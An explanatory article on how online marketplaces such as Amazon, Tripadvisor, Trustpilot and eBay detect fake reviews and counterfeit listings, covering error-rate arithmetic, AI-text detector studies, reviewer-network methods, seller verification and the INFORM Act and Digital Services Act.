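# How online marketplaces police fake reviews, counterfeit listings and AI impersonation of creators

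## What is a counterfeit on an online marketplace, and what does AI change?

An online marketplace is a website or app where many independent sellers offer goods to the public while one company runs the search, the payments and usually the reviews. Amazon, eBay and Etsy are examples. Travel sites, streaming services and video platforms work in much the same way, with outsiders supplying the hotels, songs and videos. Buyers cannot handle the goods or meet the seller first, so they rely heavily on names, pictures and star ratings, which people have forged for more than two decades. Since about 2023, generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, has made several kinds of forgery much cheaper.

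In everyday speech, a counterfeit is a copied handbag or a forged banknote. On an online marketplace, the word also has to cover fake praise for a real product and a false name on a real song, because a cheat can fake these as easily as the product itself.

### Reviews, listings and creators

A fake review is a review that does not reflect a genuine experience of the product or service, whoever or whatever wrote it. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the UK, uses nearly the same test in its *Fake reviews guidance*, asking whether a review that claims to be based on a person's genuine experience really is. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, splits the idea into cases. Its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) bars businesses from writing, selling or buying reviews that mislead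 readers about whether the reviewer exists, whether the reviewer used the product, or what happened when they did.

Businesses themselves produce many fake reviews. Tripadvisor (2025) classified 54% of the fraudulent reviews it caught in 2024 as "boosting", in which owners, staff or their associates praise their own establishment. Other businesses use review brokers, which recruit reviewers and arrange payment or refunds. Amazon and Tripadvisor sued the operators of the Italian site Comprarerecensioni.it in Milan in 2025. Amazon alleges that the site offered to reimburse people for products in return for five-star reviews. Sellers fund such schemes, which harm shoppers who trust the ratings and honest competitors who rank lower.

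It is hard to say how much of the trade runs through brokers. NBC DFW's *Here's how many fake reviews Tripadvisor found on its website in 2024* gives paid reviews as 4.8% of the fakes, while PhocusWire, a travel-industry outlet, gives 2.1% and assigns the 4.8% to vandalism, meaning malicious reviews. Both figures cover only the fakes Tripadvisor detected. Brokers have good reason to teach their reviewers to avoid detection, so the real share of paid reviews is probably higher.

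A counterfeit listing passes off goods or works as those of a brand or maker who did not produce them. A factory or trader makes the fake, and the buyer usually doesn't know it is one. The brand loses a sale and perhaps some reputation, and sellers of the genuine article are undercut. A buyer who knowingly orders a "replica" designer handbag loses nothing, so the harm falls on the brand and its honest dealers. Counterfeit listings often need fake reviews to sell. According to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*, the FTC alleged in 2024 that subscribers to Rytr, an AI writing tool, had used it to produce reviews for replica-handbag sellers, among other businesses.

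Impersonation is publishing or selling under a creator's name, voice, face or account without permission. The impostor collects money from the audience, or from the platform as royalties and advertising shares that the real creator might have earned. Fans get something other than what they came for. Impersonation does not require AI. For example, a celebrity investor from the American television show *Shark Tank* told the FTC that more than 100 consumers had emailed him after losing money on fake products sold with his picture or those of his co-stars.

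### Machine-made, false, unauthorised

People arguing about AI fakes often confuse three questions: whether a machine made the thing, whether it is false, and whether the person whose name or work it uses agreed to it. Answering one does not answer the others.

Whether content is made by AI, whether it is deceptive and whether its use is authorised are separate questions. In explaining its rule, the FTC raises the case of a business that employs a real customer to write fifty reviews of a product under different names. Those reviews are fake even though a human wrote every word. An honest review of a bad hotel is still true if a traveller who writes poor English asks a chatbot to tidy it up. *How AI bots are deceiving travelers* (Elliott, 2026) describes hosts who use AI to delete power poles and brick walls from the photographs in their Airbnb listings. The hosts have every right to publish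 these pictures, so no rights owner will complain, but the pictures mislead guests. A stolen celebrity photograph may be an accurate likeness taken by a human photographer, and the wrong lies in using it without permission.

The FTC's proposed rule would have barred reviews and testimonials by someone "who does not exist". The Commission realized this wording might cover virtual influencers, the computer-generated personalities who promote products online. It narrowed the final rule to material misrepresentation, which means an invented person is a problem only when the invention misleads. But the FTC's short summary of the rule gives "AI-generated fake reviews" as its example of a reviewer who does not exist, so readers could easily take "AI-generated" and "fake" to mean the same thing.

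Newspaper figures also often lead readers to equate AI-written reviews with fake ones. Elliott cites an estimate from Originality.ai, which sells software for detecting AI text, that more than 20% of luxury hotel reviews in 2025 were AI-generated, double the rate in 2022. He calls these reviews "the fakes" and adds that 57% of them gave five stars. But the software detects machine writing, not whether the author stayed at the hotel, and luxury hotels earn plenty of genuine five-star reviews. The Transparency Company, a watchdog business, looks for both fake reviews and AI writing. ABC News reported in December 2024 that the company had examined 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services and judged nearly 14%, or about 10 million, likely fake. It was highly confident that AI had written some or all of 2.3 million. Even if all 2.3 million were fake, they would make up less than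 a quarter of the suspected fakes. However, the company may have missed some AI text, and the figure is two years old.

Tripadvisor bans AI-generated reviews even when they are honest. Travellers submitted 31.1 million reviews to the site in 2024, and the company removed 214,000 of them as AI-generated. Becky Foley, its head of trust and safety, told CNBC, in a story that NBC DFW carried, that most AI-written reviews are not fake and come from ordinary travellers who use the technology to polish their prose. She said Tripadvisor bans them because readers do not want "a sea of sameness", which is an editorial objection. But the company's press release says it removed the 214,000 reviews "to prevent misleading content", which is hard to reconcile with her account. If her "most" holds for the reviews removed, Tripadvisor took down more than 107,000 honest reviews that year.

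Other sites have different rules on AI-assisted reviews. Spokespeople for Amazon and Trustpilot told ABC News that their companies would allow such reviews if they reflect a genuine experience, while Yelp said reviewers must write their own copy.

American regulators have changed their position on AI tools that write reviews. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of providing the means to deceive, because its review feature turned minimal input into detailed, plausible reviews. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on offering the feature. In December 2025, a Commission under new leadership set the settlement aside, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). In its *Order Reopening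 and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC reasoned that the tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for the customer to edit, and that the complaint never alleged that anyone had published the generated reviews. The Commission was also carrying out a White House instruction to undo orders that burden AI, so the reversal was partly political. The legal point is still sound. A large volume of generated reviews is suspicious, but the deception happens when someone posts a review describing an experience the customer never had.

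### How to count mistakes

Tripadvisor's system may have detected machine writing perfectly, but as a check for fake reviews it made an error every time it removed a polished but honest one. Any error rate therefore needs a stated target, and the rates below are for detecting fake reviews.

The base rate is the share of all items that are fake before any check is made. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of all fakes a system catches. The false positive rate is the share of genuine items the system wrongly flags. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged items that are genuine. It equals one minus precision, which companies quote more often. Suppose a site receives 1,000 reviews, 100 of them fake, and runs a detector over them.

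| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Genuine | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Of 1,000 reviews, 100 are fake (a base rate of 10%), and the detector catches 80 of them (a recall of 80%). It also flags 45 of the 900 genuine reviews, a false positive rate of 5%. Genuine reviews therefore make up 45 of the 125 it flags, a false discovery rate of 36%. A company could truthfully announce that it leaves 95% of honest reviewers alone, even though more than a third of its removals hit honest people.

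The gap comes from the base rate. If b is the base rate, R is recall and F is the false positive rate, then the false discovery rate is F(1 − b) / [F(1 − b) + Rb]. If only 20 of the 1,000 reviews are fake, the same detector catches 16 fakes and flags 49 genuine reviews, so the false discovery rate rises to 75%.

Nobody knows the true base rate of fakes on any large site, because a fake that fools everyone is never counted. The 10% in the table is at least realistic. Trustpilot, a consumer review site, classed 11% of the 70 million reviews it received in 2025 as fake, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026), and Tripadvisor's figure for 2024 was between 8% and 9%. Both figures include only detected fakes and depend on how the site defines a fake. Tripadvisor counts knowingly biased reviews as fakes and has become stricter about reviews that guests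 or staff write for a reward, which Foley gives as one reason why its total more than doubled from 2022. Trustpilot also reports that automated systems caught more than 90% of the fakes. This figure describes how the company divides the work between software and staff, not recall, because the denominator can only include fakes that somebody eventually found.

### What becomes cheap, and what does not

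Plausible text now costs almost nothing to produce. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, gave OpenAI's o1 model a table of household products and asked for one review per row, with slang, uneven lengths and about five mistakes for every ten reviews. They mixed 25 of the results with 25 reviews from Amazon and showed all 50 to 288 British adults. People caught 35.8% of the machine-written reviews and wrongly flagged 34.2% of the human ones, so they did little better than guessing. Seven leading language models of early 2025 caught even fewer, about 9%. The sample of reviews is small, and Meng and colleagues assumed the Amazon reviews were real, so the study tested only whether readers could spot machine-written text. But o1 is an old model by now, and its reviews were already good enough to pass as human. Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach, in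 *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, likewise found it easy to generate fake reviews with ChatGPT or DeepSeek, at whatever star rating they wanted.

AI has also made pictures easier to fake. NewsIreland.EU reports that Ireland's consumer regulator has warned of a sharp rise in social media advertisements for sites that pose as local retailers, often with AI-generated product images. Voices are easy to copy because singers and narrators have already published the recordings that a cloning program needs. The tools that fake a product photograph can also fake an invoice or a certificate of authenticity, so platforms that accept such papers as proof of honest dealing are relying on evidence that now costs very little to forge.

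Generative AI helps much less with fraud that requires a real purchase, a physical product or an established account. In the refund scheme alleged in Milan, each reviewer buys the item and is reimbursed, so every five-star review costs the seller a unit of stock, the postage and the broker's fee. AI saves the broker only a minute or so per review, because reviews are short. Meng and colleagues found that Amazon reviews of home and kitchen goods average 30 words. On a site where anyone can post without buying, writing was most of the work, and AI has removed nearly all of it. For this reason, Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems are open to mechanised fraud unless they rest on trustworthy purchase verification.

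AI should change counterfeit goods less than it changes reviews, because someone still has to sew a fake handbag and ship it. Songs, e-books and videos don't have this limit because the whole product is a file. If this distinction is right, creators who sell files are more exposed to AI than brands that sell physical goods.

The established account looks like the weakest of these barriers. An old account with a long record takes time to build, but the record is largely text, which AI can generate. Max Spero, who runs the AI-detection company Pangram Labs, told ABC News that many of the AI-generated comments he found on Yelp seemed to come from people trying to post enough to earn the site's "Elite" badge, which marks a reviewer as trustworthy.

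## How are fake reviews detected, and does that still work on AI-written text?

Before a review appears, the marketplace's software examines its words, the account that submitted it, and that account's connections to other accounts and products. Later, staff investigate suspicious cases and readers report reviews that look wrong. AI has mostly weakened the check on words, because fake reviewers can now easily avoid clumsy or copied prose. The other checks rely on purchases, sign-ins and reviewing histories, which stay the same whether a person or a chatbot writes the text.

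### Screening before publication

Amazon starts its checks when a customer clicks "Write Review", before the customer has written anything. Machine-learning models trained on past cases examine the account's ties to other accounts, its sign-in activity, its past reviews and any reports of abuse. Most reviews pass and appear straight away, according to Amazon's *Trustworthy Shopping Experience Report* (2026).

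Amazon's models also use data about the seller, including advertising, because a burst of praise may mean that the seller paid for reviews or just that advertising increased sales. Large language models then search the anomalies for signs that someone rewarded the reviewer with a gift card, a free product or a refund. This is a different task from detecting AI-written text, and the models can use more than the wording of the reviews.

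Amazon uses graph neural networks to find groups that work together. A graph is a set of points joined by links. Here the points might be accounts, products and sellers, and the links reviews or sales. A graph neural network starts with a numerical description of each point, then updates it several times using the descriptions of neighbouring points. An account with an ordinary record can therefore score as suspicious if most of its neighbours do.

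Google screens Maps reviews in a similar way. *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026) describes a scam in which someone posts fake one-star reviews and demands money to remove them. Google now tries to block these reviews before they go live. If a sudden spike of spam still reaches a business, Google deletes the fakes, pauses new reviews, alerts the owner and shows visitors a banner explaining the pause. The pause stops the attack without Google having to judge each review, but it also prevents honest customers from posting.

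Platforms keep the details of their systems secret, presumably so that cheats can't study them. Most of what outsiders know about error rates comes from researchers who built their own detectors or tested commercial ones.

### What the words give away

The experiment by Meng and colleagues showed that people are poor judges of whether a machine wrote a review. The British volunteers were right 50.8% of the time, and their accuracy was unrelated to their confidence or their familiarity with language models. They distrusted glowing praise, so they often rejected genuine five-star reviews and accepted machine-written complaints. That bias would help anyone who wanted to attack a competitor with fake reviews.

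The seven general-purpose language models did no better, with accuracy between 36% and 50%. Most labelled nearly every review genuine. Grok-3 labelled all 50 genuine, and o1 identified only about 1% of the fakes, although it had written them itself. The models were much more accurate on long genuine reviews than on short ones, but less accurate on long fakes than on short ones, which suggests they treated length as a sign of authenticity.

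Dedicated AI-text detectors do far better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including 200 Amazon reviews. They had four leading models of the time each write a matching version of every passage. The table below shows the results for the Amazon reviews, with the last column giving the range across the four models.

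| Detector | Human reviews wrongly flagged as AI | AI reviews missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.5% | 0–0.5% |
| Originality.ai | 1.7% | 0–1.6% |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 0.5–5% |
| RoBERTa (open source) | 30.6% | 25.5–51% |

AI-written text seems to contain statistical patterns that people don't notice. *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems*, a 2026 paper, found that human reviews used a more varied vocabulary and a wider range of emotions than AI reviews, which mostly expressed admiration. A trained classifier can learn patterns like these from thousands of examples, while a volunteer reading 50 reviews without feedback has little chance to learn them.

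The two experiments are therefore compatible, but the commercial detectors were tested under easier conditions than they would face on a marketplace. Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's cut-off score to suit the texts they were testing. On a scale from 0 to 1, Pangram's best cut-off was 0.008 for Amazon reviews and 1.0 for novels, and an ordinary customer would have no way to know which cut-off to use. Jabarian and Imas also asked the AI models only to match the substance and structure of the human text. Meng and colleagues asked for slang and spelling mistakes, but nobody ran the commercial detectors on those reviews.

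Length is a bigger problem. The human Amazon reviews in Jabarian and Imas's sample averaged 80 words, but those in the home and kitchen category that Meng and colleagues studied averaged 30, and only 10% exceeded 60. On Amazon reviews of under 50 words, Pangram's false positive rate rose to 1.9% and GPTZero's to 3.0%, while Originality.ai did not score some short texts at all. Pangram has since stopped giving verdicts on anything under 50 words. That is sensible when the evidence is weak, but it means the most accurate of the four detectors would give no verdict on most home and kitchen reviews, and anyone generating fake reviews can avoid it by asking for short ones.

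Detectors miss more AI text when it imitates a particular author. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the three commercial products on passages of about 500 words. They caught almost all the text a model wrote from a plain prompt. But when the model was given five passages by one author and told to copy the style, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. The misses were most common in scientific writing and rare in fiction. Reviews are much shorter, and a broker could give a model hundreds of genuine ones to copy, so a determined cheat may evade detection more than 10% of the time. Cheats can also use commercial "humanizers", which rewrite AI text to avoid detection. Jabarian and Imas found that one of them, StealthGPT, made GPTZero miss about half or more of the AI text in most genres, though Pangram still caught nearly all the long passages.

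In *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*, Pangram's founder, Spero (2025), ran the company's detector on 30,000 reviews from the front pages of 500 bestselling products. It flagged 909 as AI-written, and 74% of those gave five stars, against 59% of the human reviews. If the false positive rate matched the 0.5% that Jabarian and Imas found, about 150 of the 909 were written by humans. Spero sells the detector and so has an interest in alarming figures, but 3% is not alarming. A 2026 paper, *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, applied a newer version of Pangram to a sample of Etsy product descriptions. The detector flagged none of the 2,295 from before ChatGPT as mostly AI-written, and fewer than 4% of the 2,256 later ones. Sellers are allowed to use AI for their descriptions, so the second figure measures only how common the practice is.

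Spero also found that 93% of the flagged reviews carried Amazon's "Verified Purchase" label, and concluded that the label is no longer reliable. But the label only ever showed that the account had bought the product. Sellers may have recruited and refunded some of these buyers, and an AI-text detector can't tell them from honest customers who used a chatbot.

### Accounts and timing

Reviewing behaviour can suggest that reviews are fake, however the text is written. A product may get no reviews for weeks and then thirty in two days, receive only five-star ratings, or attract accounts that have never reviewed anything else. Each pattern can have an innocent explanation. Amazon points out that a product gathering reviews quickly "might simply be great". Platforms therefore combine many weak signals.

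Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, used timing to look for AI-written reviews without reading any text. They studied 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024, some of which were verified, meaning tied to a confirmed transaction. They reasoned that if cheats were using AI, a better or cheaper model should change the unverified reviews more than the verified ones. They therefore compared the two groups within the same companies, just before and just after OpenAI released new models or cut its prices.

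In the seven days after a new AI model was released, unverified ratings on Trustpilot fell relative to verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star reviews. Price cuts did not have this effect, which makes sense because the text of a 30-word review already cost less than a hundredth of a cent at March 2023 prices, too little for a further cut to matter. New models also brought short surges in the number of reviews. The changes in ratings were small, but they were measured in reviews that had already passed Trustpilot's filters.

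Lerman and colleagues suspect that firms were using AI to attack their rivals. They concede that Trustpilot may simply be better at removing self-praise, which would leave the attacks more visible. Some of the unverified reviews may also be genuine complaints from angry customers who were never invited to leave a review and found a better chatbot helpful in writing one. The study shows that new models changed what people posted, but it can't show how many of the posts were fake.

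### The product-reviewer network

The product-reviewer network links products that share reviewers. It can reveal which sellers buy reviews, because they tend to buy them from the same people. He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting fake-review buyers using network structure*, measured how well the network identifies these sellers' products, using products whose sellers they had observed buying reviews. Many earlier studies had trained models on fakes written in a laboratory or on reviews that a platform had already filtered out, so the models had no examples of the fakes that platforms miss.

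Research assistants visited private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers, and drew a random sample of about 1,500 products between October 2019 and June 2020. On average, each group had about 16,000 members and 568 requests a day. The seller and the reviewer agreed terms by private message, the reviewer bought the product and posted five stars, and the seller refunded the price through PayPal, sometimes with a commission. Nobody in these groups was seeking negative reviews, and He and colleagues explain that attacking a competitor on Amazon means paying full price for its product. Unverified reviewers on Trustpilot don't have to buy anything, which may help explain why Lerman and colleagues found a shift towards one-star reviews there.

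For comparison, He and colleagues took the two products that appeared most often in the search results around the time of each seller's first Facebook post. These 2,714 competitors were in the same subcategories and had similar search rankings. They then linked every pair of products that shared a reviewer and calculated four measures for each product.

A product's degree is the total number of reviewers it shares with other products, called its neighbours. Eigenvector centrality also depends on how well connected those neighbours are, because a product's score is proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores. PageRank, which Google first used to rank web pages, works similarly but divides each neighbour's score among all of that neighbour's links. The clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of a product's neighbours that also share reviewers with each other. If a phone case has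 four neighbours, they form six pairs, and if five of those pairs share reviewers, the coefficient is 5/6, or 0.83.

Sellers who recruit fake reviewers from the same group have trouble hiding it, because their products share many more reviewers than ordinary products would. If two products draw n₁ and n₂ reviewers at random from a pool of N people, they will share n₁n₂/N on average. With 100 reviewers each, that is 0.001 for a pool of 10 million ordinary customers and about 0.6 for a Facebook group of 16,000, or more than 600 times as many. Real customers don't choose at random, since people who buy kettles also buy toasters, but the gap is too large for that to explain. To avoid the overlap, a seller would need reviewers who worked for nobody else, and a broker's business depends on using the same people repeatedly.

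He and colleagues trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on 80% of the products and tested them on the other 20%. Recall is the share of review-buying products that the model correctly flagged, and the true negative rate is the share of comparison products that it correctly cleared. The last column, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that the model gives a random review-buying product a higher score than a random comparison product.

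| Information used | Recall | True negative rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.797 | 0.839 | 0.890 |
| Metadata (ratings, timing, number of reviews and so on) | 0.748 | 0.858 | 0.874 |
| Text | 0.559 | 0.929 | 0.857 |
| Images | 0.343 | 0.792 | 0.592 |
| All features | 0.832 | 0.881 | 0.932 |

Using only two network measures, the clustering coefficient and eigenvector centrality, worked almost as well as using all four. The text model used the 1,000 most distinctive words in each product's reviews and missed 44% of the fake-review buyers. This was years before anyone could have used ChatGPT to disguise the wording.

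But the network model's lead over metadata is narrow, and its false positive rate on the comparison products was 16.1%, against 7.1% for the text model. Recall doesn't measure false positives, although He and colleagues argue that the network model's high recall is especially important to a platform that wants to avoid them. Part of the difference in false positives comes from the threshold used for each model, and the AUC suggests that the network model ranks products better overall. Some of the apparent false positives may also be correct, because a competitor could have bought reviews in a group that nobody was monitoring.

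The better argument for using the reviewer network is that a seller can easily change the wording of reviews or spread out their timing, but can't easily change who the reviewers are. This is reasoning by He and colleagues, who did not test it against sellers trying to evade the method, and their data predates ChatGPT. Still, the network measures don't use the text of reviews, so AI-written prose shouldn't affect them. Cheap accounts would be a more serious threat because they would enlarge the pool of reviewers.

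A platform may not know which sellers are buying reviews, so He and colleagues also tried the method without that knowledge. An algorithm sorted about 65,000 home and kitchen products, with 11 million reviews, into 20 groups by their network measures and metadata. Two groups, with 3.4% of the products, held about 70% of those that the earlier model identified as review buyers. This check is partly circular because the model and the sorting used the same kinds of information. The model also flagged only about 1,300 products, although at its false positive rate in testing, 11.9%, it would have flagged more than 7,000 honest ones. Ordinary products may be easier to recognize as honest than close competitors of review buyers, or the model may have worked poorly on new data and missed buyers as well.

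Newer work tries to identify fake reviewers rather than the products that use them. Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, used only public data and recovered 92.2% of the recruited reviewers they had independently observed. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 were for products independently seen in Facebook groups where brokers recruit reviewers. This is strong evidence that the method's top-ranked results are accurate, but it doesn't show how many honest reviewers the method would flag further down the ranking. The 92.2% also covers only recruits whom somebody managed to observe, and they may have been more careless than the rest.

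Overgoor and colleagues then applied the method to a public collection of Amazon reviews released in 2023. They estimate that about one in eight verified-purchase five-star reviews, and nearly one in five of all five-star reviews, belong to structures that look like coordinated recruitment. Some may be from ordinary customers caught up in a campaign, so these figures are not a count of fakes. Even half that rate would mean Amazon had published a lot of bought praise. The estimates also complicate the experiment by Meng and colleagues, who took their 25 "real" reviews from the same collection. Most were probably five-star reviews, so two to four of them could have come from recruits.

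### Investigators, user reports and undercover tests

Staff handle cases that software can't settle, and they can look beyond the platform. Amazon's investigators track people who solicit fake reviews, and the company took action against thousands of them in 2024. Investigators can also follow brokers into Facebook groups, as He's research assistants did. This work is slow, so software does most of the removal. Trustpilot's automated systems found about 82% of fakes, according to its 2024 report, cited by Lerman and colleagues.

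Reports from shoppers and businesses are another source of evidence. Amazon's product pages let customers report a suspicious product or seller, and the company says it analyses more than 90 million customer interactions a week, including complaints, reviews and calls to customer service. Reports can reveal things the platform has no data on, such as a card in the box offering money for five stars, but they work only if someone acts on them. The British consumer organisation Which? spoke to a sole trader whose Facebook rating fell from five stars to less than three after 11 malicious reviews. When his regular customers reported the reviews, Facebook replied that they broke no rules.

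That case comes from an undercover test that Walsh reported for Which? in *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews*, apparently in 2022. The organisation invented a business called Gold Lion Labs and paid a broker for positive reviews. Within a week, 19 reviews appeared on Google. After three weeks, the company had 19 five-star reviews on Trustpilot and a score of 4.6, compared with an average of 3.6 in its category. Two separate Trustpilot accounts posted the same five-star review, which said in French that both the company and its reviews were fake. A system that screened the text for meaning could easily have caught it.

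The network would also have exposed the broker. On Facebook, 19 of the profiles that had praised Gold Lion Labs had also reviewed the same 168 businesses in Britain and elsewhere. All of the fake company's reviewers had given five stars to the same Mexican restaurant in Oregon. Walsh found these overlaps by reading profiles, a manual version of what He and colleagues did by computer. Facebook at first removed only 18 of the 29 profiles that Which? reported, and took more than a month to remove the rest.

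Undercover tests are valuable because the tester knows for certain which reviews are fake. This one involved a single broker and one invented company. Walsh counts the reviews that appeared but doesn't say how many the broker tried to post, so the share that the filters caught is unknown. Large language models have also improved greatly since then, and repeating the test would show whether the platforms' filters have kept up.

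### What the removal totals measure

Companies usually answer such criticism with a number. These are the latest annual totals from four of the large sites.

| Site | Year | Blocked or removed | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | 2025 | over 292 million | over 1 billion published |
| Amazon | 2025 | "hundreds of millions" | no matching total |
| Trustpilot | 2025 | 7.8 million | 70 million received |
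| Tripadvisor | 2024 | between 8% and 9% of submissions | 31.1 million submitted |

Google's figure counts every review that broke its policies, not just fakes. Amazon used to give a slightly more precise figure, for suspected fakes it had blocked. It reported more than 200 million in 2022, 250 million in 2023 and 275 million in 2024.

The number of reviews a site removes includes both fakes and genuine reviews removed by mistake. Nobody outside the company can see how many of each there are, or how many fakes got through. Google's figures of 292 million reviews removed and 1 billion published could therefore fit very different results, even assuming for simplicity that every policy violation is a fake. If people posted 350 million fakes and Google caught 280 million, it also removed 12 million genuine reviews, and its recall was 80%. If people posted 600 million fakes and Google caught only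 200 million, it removed 92 million genuine reviews, its recall was 33%, and 400 million of the published reviews were fake.

Amazon's published minimum for removals rose by a tenth between 2023 and 2024, which suggests that the real total grew too. The increase could reflect better detection, more attempts, more mistaken removals or some mixture. AI text makes the total even harder to interpret, because it lets people post clumsy fakes in bulk with less effort, and filters catch those easily. A site could therefore report record removals while missing more of the careful fakes.

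To measure what share of fakes a filter catches, someone has to find fakes without using that filter, as He and colleagues did in the Facebook groups. To measure how many of the removed reviews were genuine, someone has to check a random sample of them, which only the platform or a regulator with access can do. Without these checks, removal figures don't show how well detection works. Trustpilot removed about 6% of reviews as fake according to its 2024 report, roughly the same share as in earlier years, and 11% in 2025. More AI-written fakes could explain the increase, but so could better software or a stricter definition of a fake.

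## How are counterfeit listings kept out?

Marketplaces check sellers when they register, scan listings for misused brand names and pictures, and give brands tools to remove counterfeit listings that the scans miss. These checks cover documents, words and images. Marketplaces check the goods themselves only through serial codes and physical inspection, which they use for a limited range of products.

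### Opening an account

Amazon asks every new seller for government-issued identification, business credentials, bank statements and proof of address. Software looks for signs of forgery and compares the details with databases where it can. Since 2021 applicants have also had to go through their documents one-to-one with an employee, according to the risk assessment Amazon wrote for the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that makes platforms handle notices and appeals and publish figures on moderation. The assessment also describes a quicker alternative added in 2024, a live video check in which applicants show that they physically hold their identity document.

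A live check makes it harder to register with a forged or stolen passport, but it can't show who will run the account afterwards. Amazon says that criminals pay people to open accounts in their own names, then sell the accounts to others. These applicants use their own genuine documents, so even perfect forgery detection would pass them. In 2025 the company helped Chinese police detain 151 brokers who had recruited or tricked people into opening such accounts.

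Amazon keeps watching sellers after they register. Its software looks for links to people the company has banned, and unusual activity can lead Amazon to verify a seller again. An account that sold phone cables for a year and then listed 400 designer watches would be an obvious candidate for another check. Someone who bought an account and continued its old business for a few months would be much harder to spot.

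Walmart also verifies identities and businesses before sellers can join, and its *Building Trust, Powering Progress* (2025) acknowledges that fraudulent sellers fake their credentials. PYMNTS's *Walmart Marketplace Hit by Scammers and Counterfeit Goods* reports on a CNBC investigation that found at least 43 sellers on Walmart's site using another business's identity. Some sellers and Walmart workers told CNBC that the company had relaxed its vetting to compete with Amazon. One of the 43 posed as Lifeworks-ACS, which provides services for people with developmental disabilities. More than a dozen customers returned counterfeits to its owner, Elaine Damo, who hadn't sold them. Confirming that a business exists doesn't confirm that the applicant owns it, but a phone call to the real firm probably would have exposed the impostor.

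### What the law requires

The US INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, requires marketplaces to identify their larger sellers. It covers anyone who, within twelve months, makes at least 200 sales of new or unused consumer goods on one marketplace and takes in at least $5,000. According to the FTC, the marketplace then has ten days to collect the seller's bank, tax and contact details and ten more to verify them. Once a seller's revenue on the site reaches $20,000 a year, the marketplace must show buyers the seller's name, address and contact details. It must suspend a seller who fails to provide the information within ten days of a warning.

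These thresholds leave room for expensive fakes. A seller of 150 counterfeit handbags at $1,000 each takes $150,000 without reaching 200 sales. Second-hand goods don't count, although resale sites do much of the trade in luxury bags and watches. The Act requires marketplaces to ensure that documents are not misappropriated, but it also lets them presume that the information in a valid government tax document is correct. That presumption could help an impostor who has obtained a real firm's papers. Disclosure doesn't help much in such a case, because buyers see the victim's address, which is presumably how the returns reached Damo.

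Under Article 30 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform must obtain a professional seller's name, address, contact details, identity document and payment account before the seller can offer goods to EU consumers, regardless of sales volume. It must also show buyers who the seller is and make its best efforts to check that the information is reliable. The rule doesn't apply to private individuals selling their own belongings, or to small platforms. On Amazon's EU sites, buyers can click through to each seller's name, address and trade-register entry.

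There is little evidence that either law has reduced the number of fakes. The first case under the INFORM Act came in September 2025, more than two years after the law took effect. The FTC alleged that Temu had not given shoppers a telephone line for reporting suspicious sellers and had left required seller details off its mobile website and its game-style listings. Temu settled for $2 million, according to the Justice Department's *Temu Agrees to $2M Civil Penalty and Injunction* (2025), and must show the missing information. The sum equals the maximum penalty for about 40 violations. Because the case concerned missing notices, the government did not have to count counterfeits to bring it.

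Temu's much larger European penalty also had little to do with counterfeits. In May 2026 the European Commission fined the company €200 million under the DSA for failing to properly assess the risk of illegal products on its site, according to *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). The evidence concerned unsafe chargers and baby toys. Amazon argues that its own controls were in place long before the DSA, in which case the law deserves little credit for their results.

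### Scanning the listing

Amazon scans billions of attempted changes to its product pages every day. It checks edits as well as new listings, because a seller could publish a harmless page and later add a brand's name or photographs. The software compares text, logos and images with registered trademarks and copyrighted works. Multimodal language models, which process text and pictures together, can also flag a listing that combines a blurred logo with a suspiciously low price, even if neither would be enough alone. When the software finds a possible problem, it blocks the listing or sends it to an investigator.

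Much of the material for these comparisons comes from a brand registry, a database where brands record their trademarks, logos and products. Amazon's registry is free, but a brand must have a registered trademark or, if it uses one of Amazon's partner law firms, a pending application. Small makers with neither get much less protection. To help new brands, Amazon now also monitors social media and other retailers for products that are quickly becoming popular. Amazon says that in 2025 it blocked infringing listings of one viral product eight days before the brand sent it any information, but it doesn't say how many viral products it missed.

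Registration also limits who can create or edit a brand's listings to the brand itself, Amazon and sellers with a good record of selling its goods. This stops a stranger from rewriting a page, but a counterfeiter may not need to, because each product on Amazon has a single page to which every seller adds an offer. A counterfeiter who joins the page for a genuine perfume gets the brand's own photographs and description, so a scan of the page finds nothing wrong. Amazon has to rely instead on the seller's record, the price, complaints from buyers or paperwork about where the stock came from.

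On eBay, where many people sell single second-hand items, sellers usually write their own listings and take their own photographs. That gives the software more to examine, although a seller can photograph a genuine bag and ship a fake one. eBay's *Global Transparency Report 2025* (2026) says its algorithms blocked 56 million listings for intellectual-property problems in 2025. eBay's *Transparency Report 2023* (2023) counted 88 million suspected counterfeits blocked in 2022. The two categories may not match, and a lower total doesn't show whether the filter got better or worse.

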